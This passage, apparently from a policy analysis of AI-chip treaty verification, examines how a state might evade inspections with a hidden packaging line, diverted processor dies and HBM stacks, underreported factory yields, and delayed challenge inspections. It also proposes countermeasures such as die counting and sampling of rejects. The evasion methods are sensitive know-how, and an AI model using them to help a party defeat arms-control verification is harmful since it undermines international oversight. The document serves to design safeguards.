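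Most of these reasons do not apply to packaging alone. BOE's $147 million pilot line uses tools similar to those in other industries. Scher and Thiergart assume that a state might spend billions of dollars to evade an agreement, so the cost of such a line would not stop it. They also recognise that supply-chain tracking could become less effective if other ways of producing chips became viable. A hidden packaging line would be a partial example, since it would replace only the last steps of production.

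Harack and colleagues point out that secret chip production is naturally limited because money and skilled people committed to known factories are not available for hidden ones. A packaging line is too cheap for this limit to matter much. Skilled people are scarcer than money, because only a few dozen companies have worked seriously on glass cores. Inspectors could ask those companies which engineers had left and where they went. An engineer who moved from a glass-core pilot line to a phone-glass factory would be worth interviewing, although the factory might have an innocent reason for the hire.

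A tip would still have to lead to an inspection. Governments are often reluctant to share intelligence because doing so can expose a source. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council approves challenge inspections (surprise visits) and needs consensus for the decisions it initiates. The United States or China might therefore be able to block an inspection of its own plant.

Delay would also help the state. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* notes that inspections need the host's agreement, which can leave time to hide a violation. The state could quickly remove the bonders and memory, though plating lines and etching baths would be hard to move. Inspectors who arrived a week late might find a glass line with a plausible civilian purpose and no sign of an AI chip.

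### Counting dies and memory

If inspectors could account for every processor die and HBM stack, the gap in the tool registry would matter much less. Suppose that a state has $D$ unrecorded processor dies and $H$ unrecorded stacks, that each package uses $h$ stacks, and that the state has enough substrates. The number of working accelerators it can make is then

$$A = y_a \, y_r \, \min\!\left(D,\ \frac{H}{h}\right)$$

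where $y_a$ and $y_r$ are the assembly yield and survival share, as before. If either $D$ or $H$ is zero, so is the output.

Chip tracking is the strongest reason not to worry much about glass. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that inspectors could track each chip from fabrication to installation, and that governments could halt production if tracking failed. They also think tracking would keep working even if a violation required fewer chips. If a treaty required dies to be counted as they left the wafer factory, its drafters would not need to predict new packaging methods.

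The safeguard does not cover parts that a state already has. Most of the 13 million HBM stacks that Chinese firms reportedly bought from Samsung have probably gone into products by now. If 5% remained, the state would have 650,000 stacks, enough for about 108,000 packages with six stacks each. At the yields assumed earlier, about 93,000 accelerators would work, provided the state also had the processors. A line like BOE's could assemble them in about five months.

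The draft treaty has a gap for loose HBM stacks and unpackaged processor dies. Article V requires each member to list its AI chips in clusters above a certain size, and Article VI tracks newly produced chips. A loose HBM stack made before the treaty took effect is neither an AI chip under the draft's definition nor newly produced. An unpackaged processor die might count as an AI chip, but it is not part of a working cluster. Adding both to the opening declarations would fix this. The draft already closes a related route by forbidding members to salvage components from scrapped AI hardware without permission.

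Parts could also be diverted from monitored factories after the treaty began. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* includes falsely reporting that chips have been melted among the possible tricks. A wafer factory could similarly underreport its yield. Suppose a factory processes 10,000 wafers a year, each with 60 large processor dies. If 65% of the dies work but the factory reports 60%, it can divert 30,000 good ones as supposed rejects, enough to supply the pilot line for about six weeks.

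Guarding the factory gate would not reliably stop this, because the parts are so small. Under the 1987 US-Soviet ban on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry one. But the bare silicon for 10,000 accelerators, with six HBM stacks each, takes up only about 12 litres. Even in protective trays, which need much more room, it would all fit in a van. Inspectors would do better to keep the rejected dies, test a random sample and watch the factory destroy the rest.

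If 5% of the reported rejects worked, a random sample of 60 would include at least one working die about 95% of the time. In the example above, if the factory handed over all the reported rejects, one in eight would work, so a sample of 60 would almost certainly expose the false yield. If the factory had already removed the working dies, it would have fewer rejects than it reported, and a count would reveal the shortfall.

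Hidden data centres might not reveal the line. Satellites might find a site with 10,000 accelerators, the number the pilot line could make in about 16 days, but the state could spread them over several smaller sites.

However, a stockpile of parts does not by itself give a state a reason to build a secret packaging line. A state that planned ahead could have its dies and memory packaged at an ordinary plant before the treaty began, then hide the finished accelerators. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million existing AI chips may be impossible to trace to an owner, more than four times what the pilot line would make in a year. Leaving some existing accelerators undeclared would be simpler than building a new line and would not require working glass cores.

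A hidden line is useful if the state runs out of packaging capacity before the treaty begins, or if it can keep diverting dies and memory afterwards. In the second case, the line could keep producing accelerators for years. Inspectors looking for the line would learn more from missing dies and memory than from purchases of glass.
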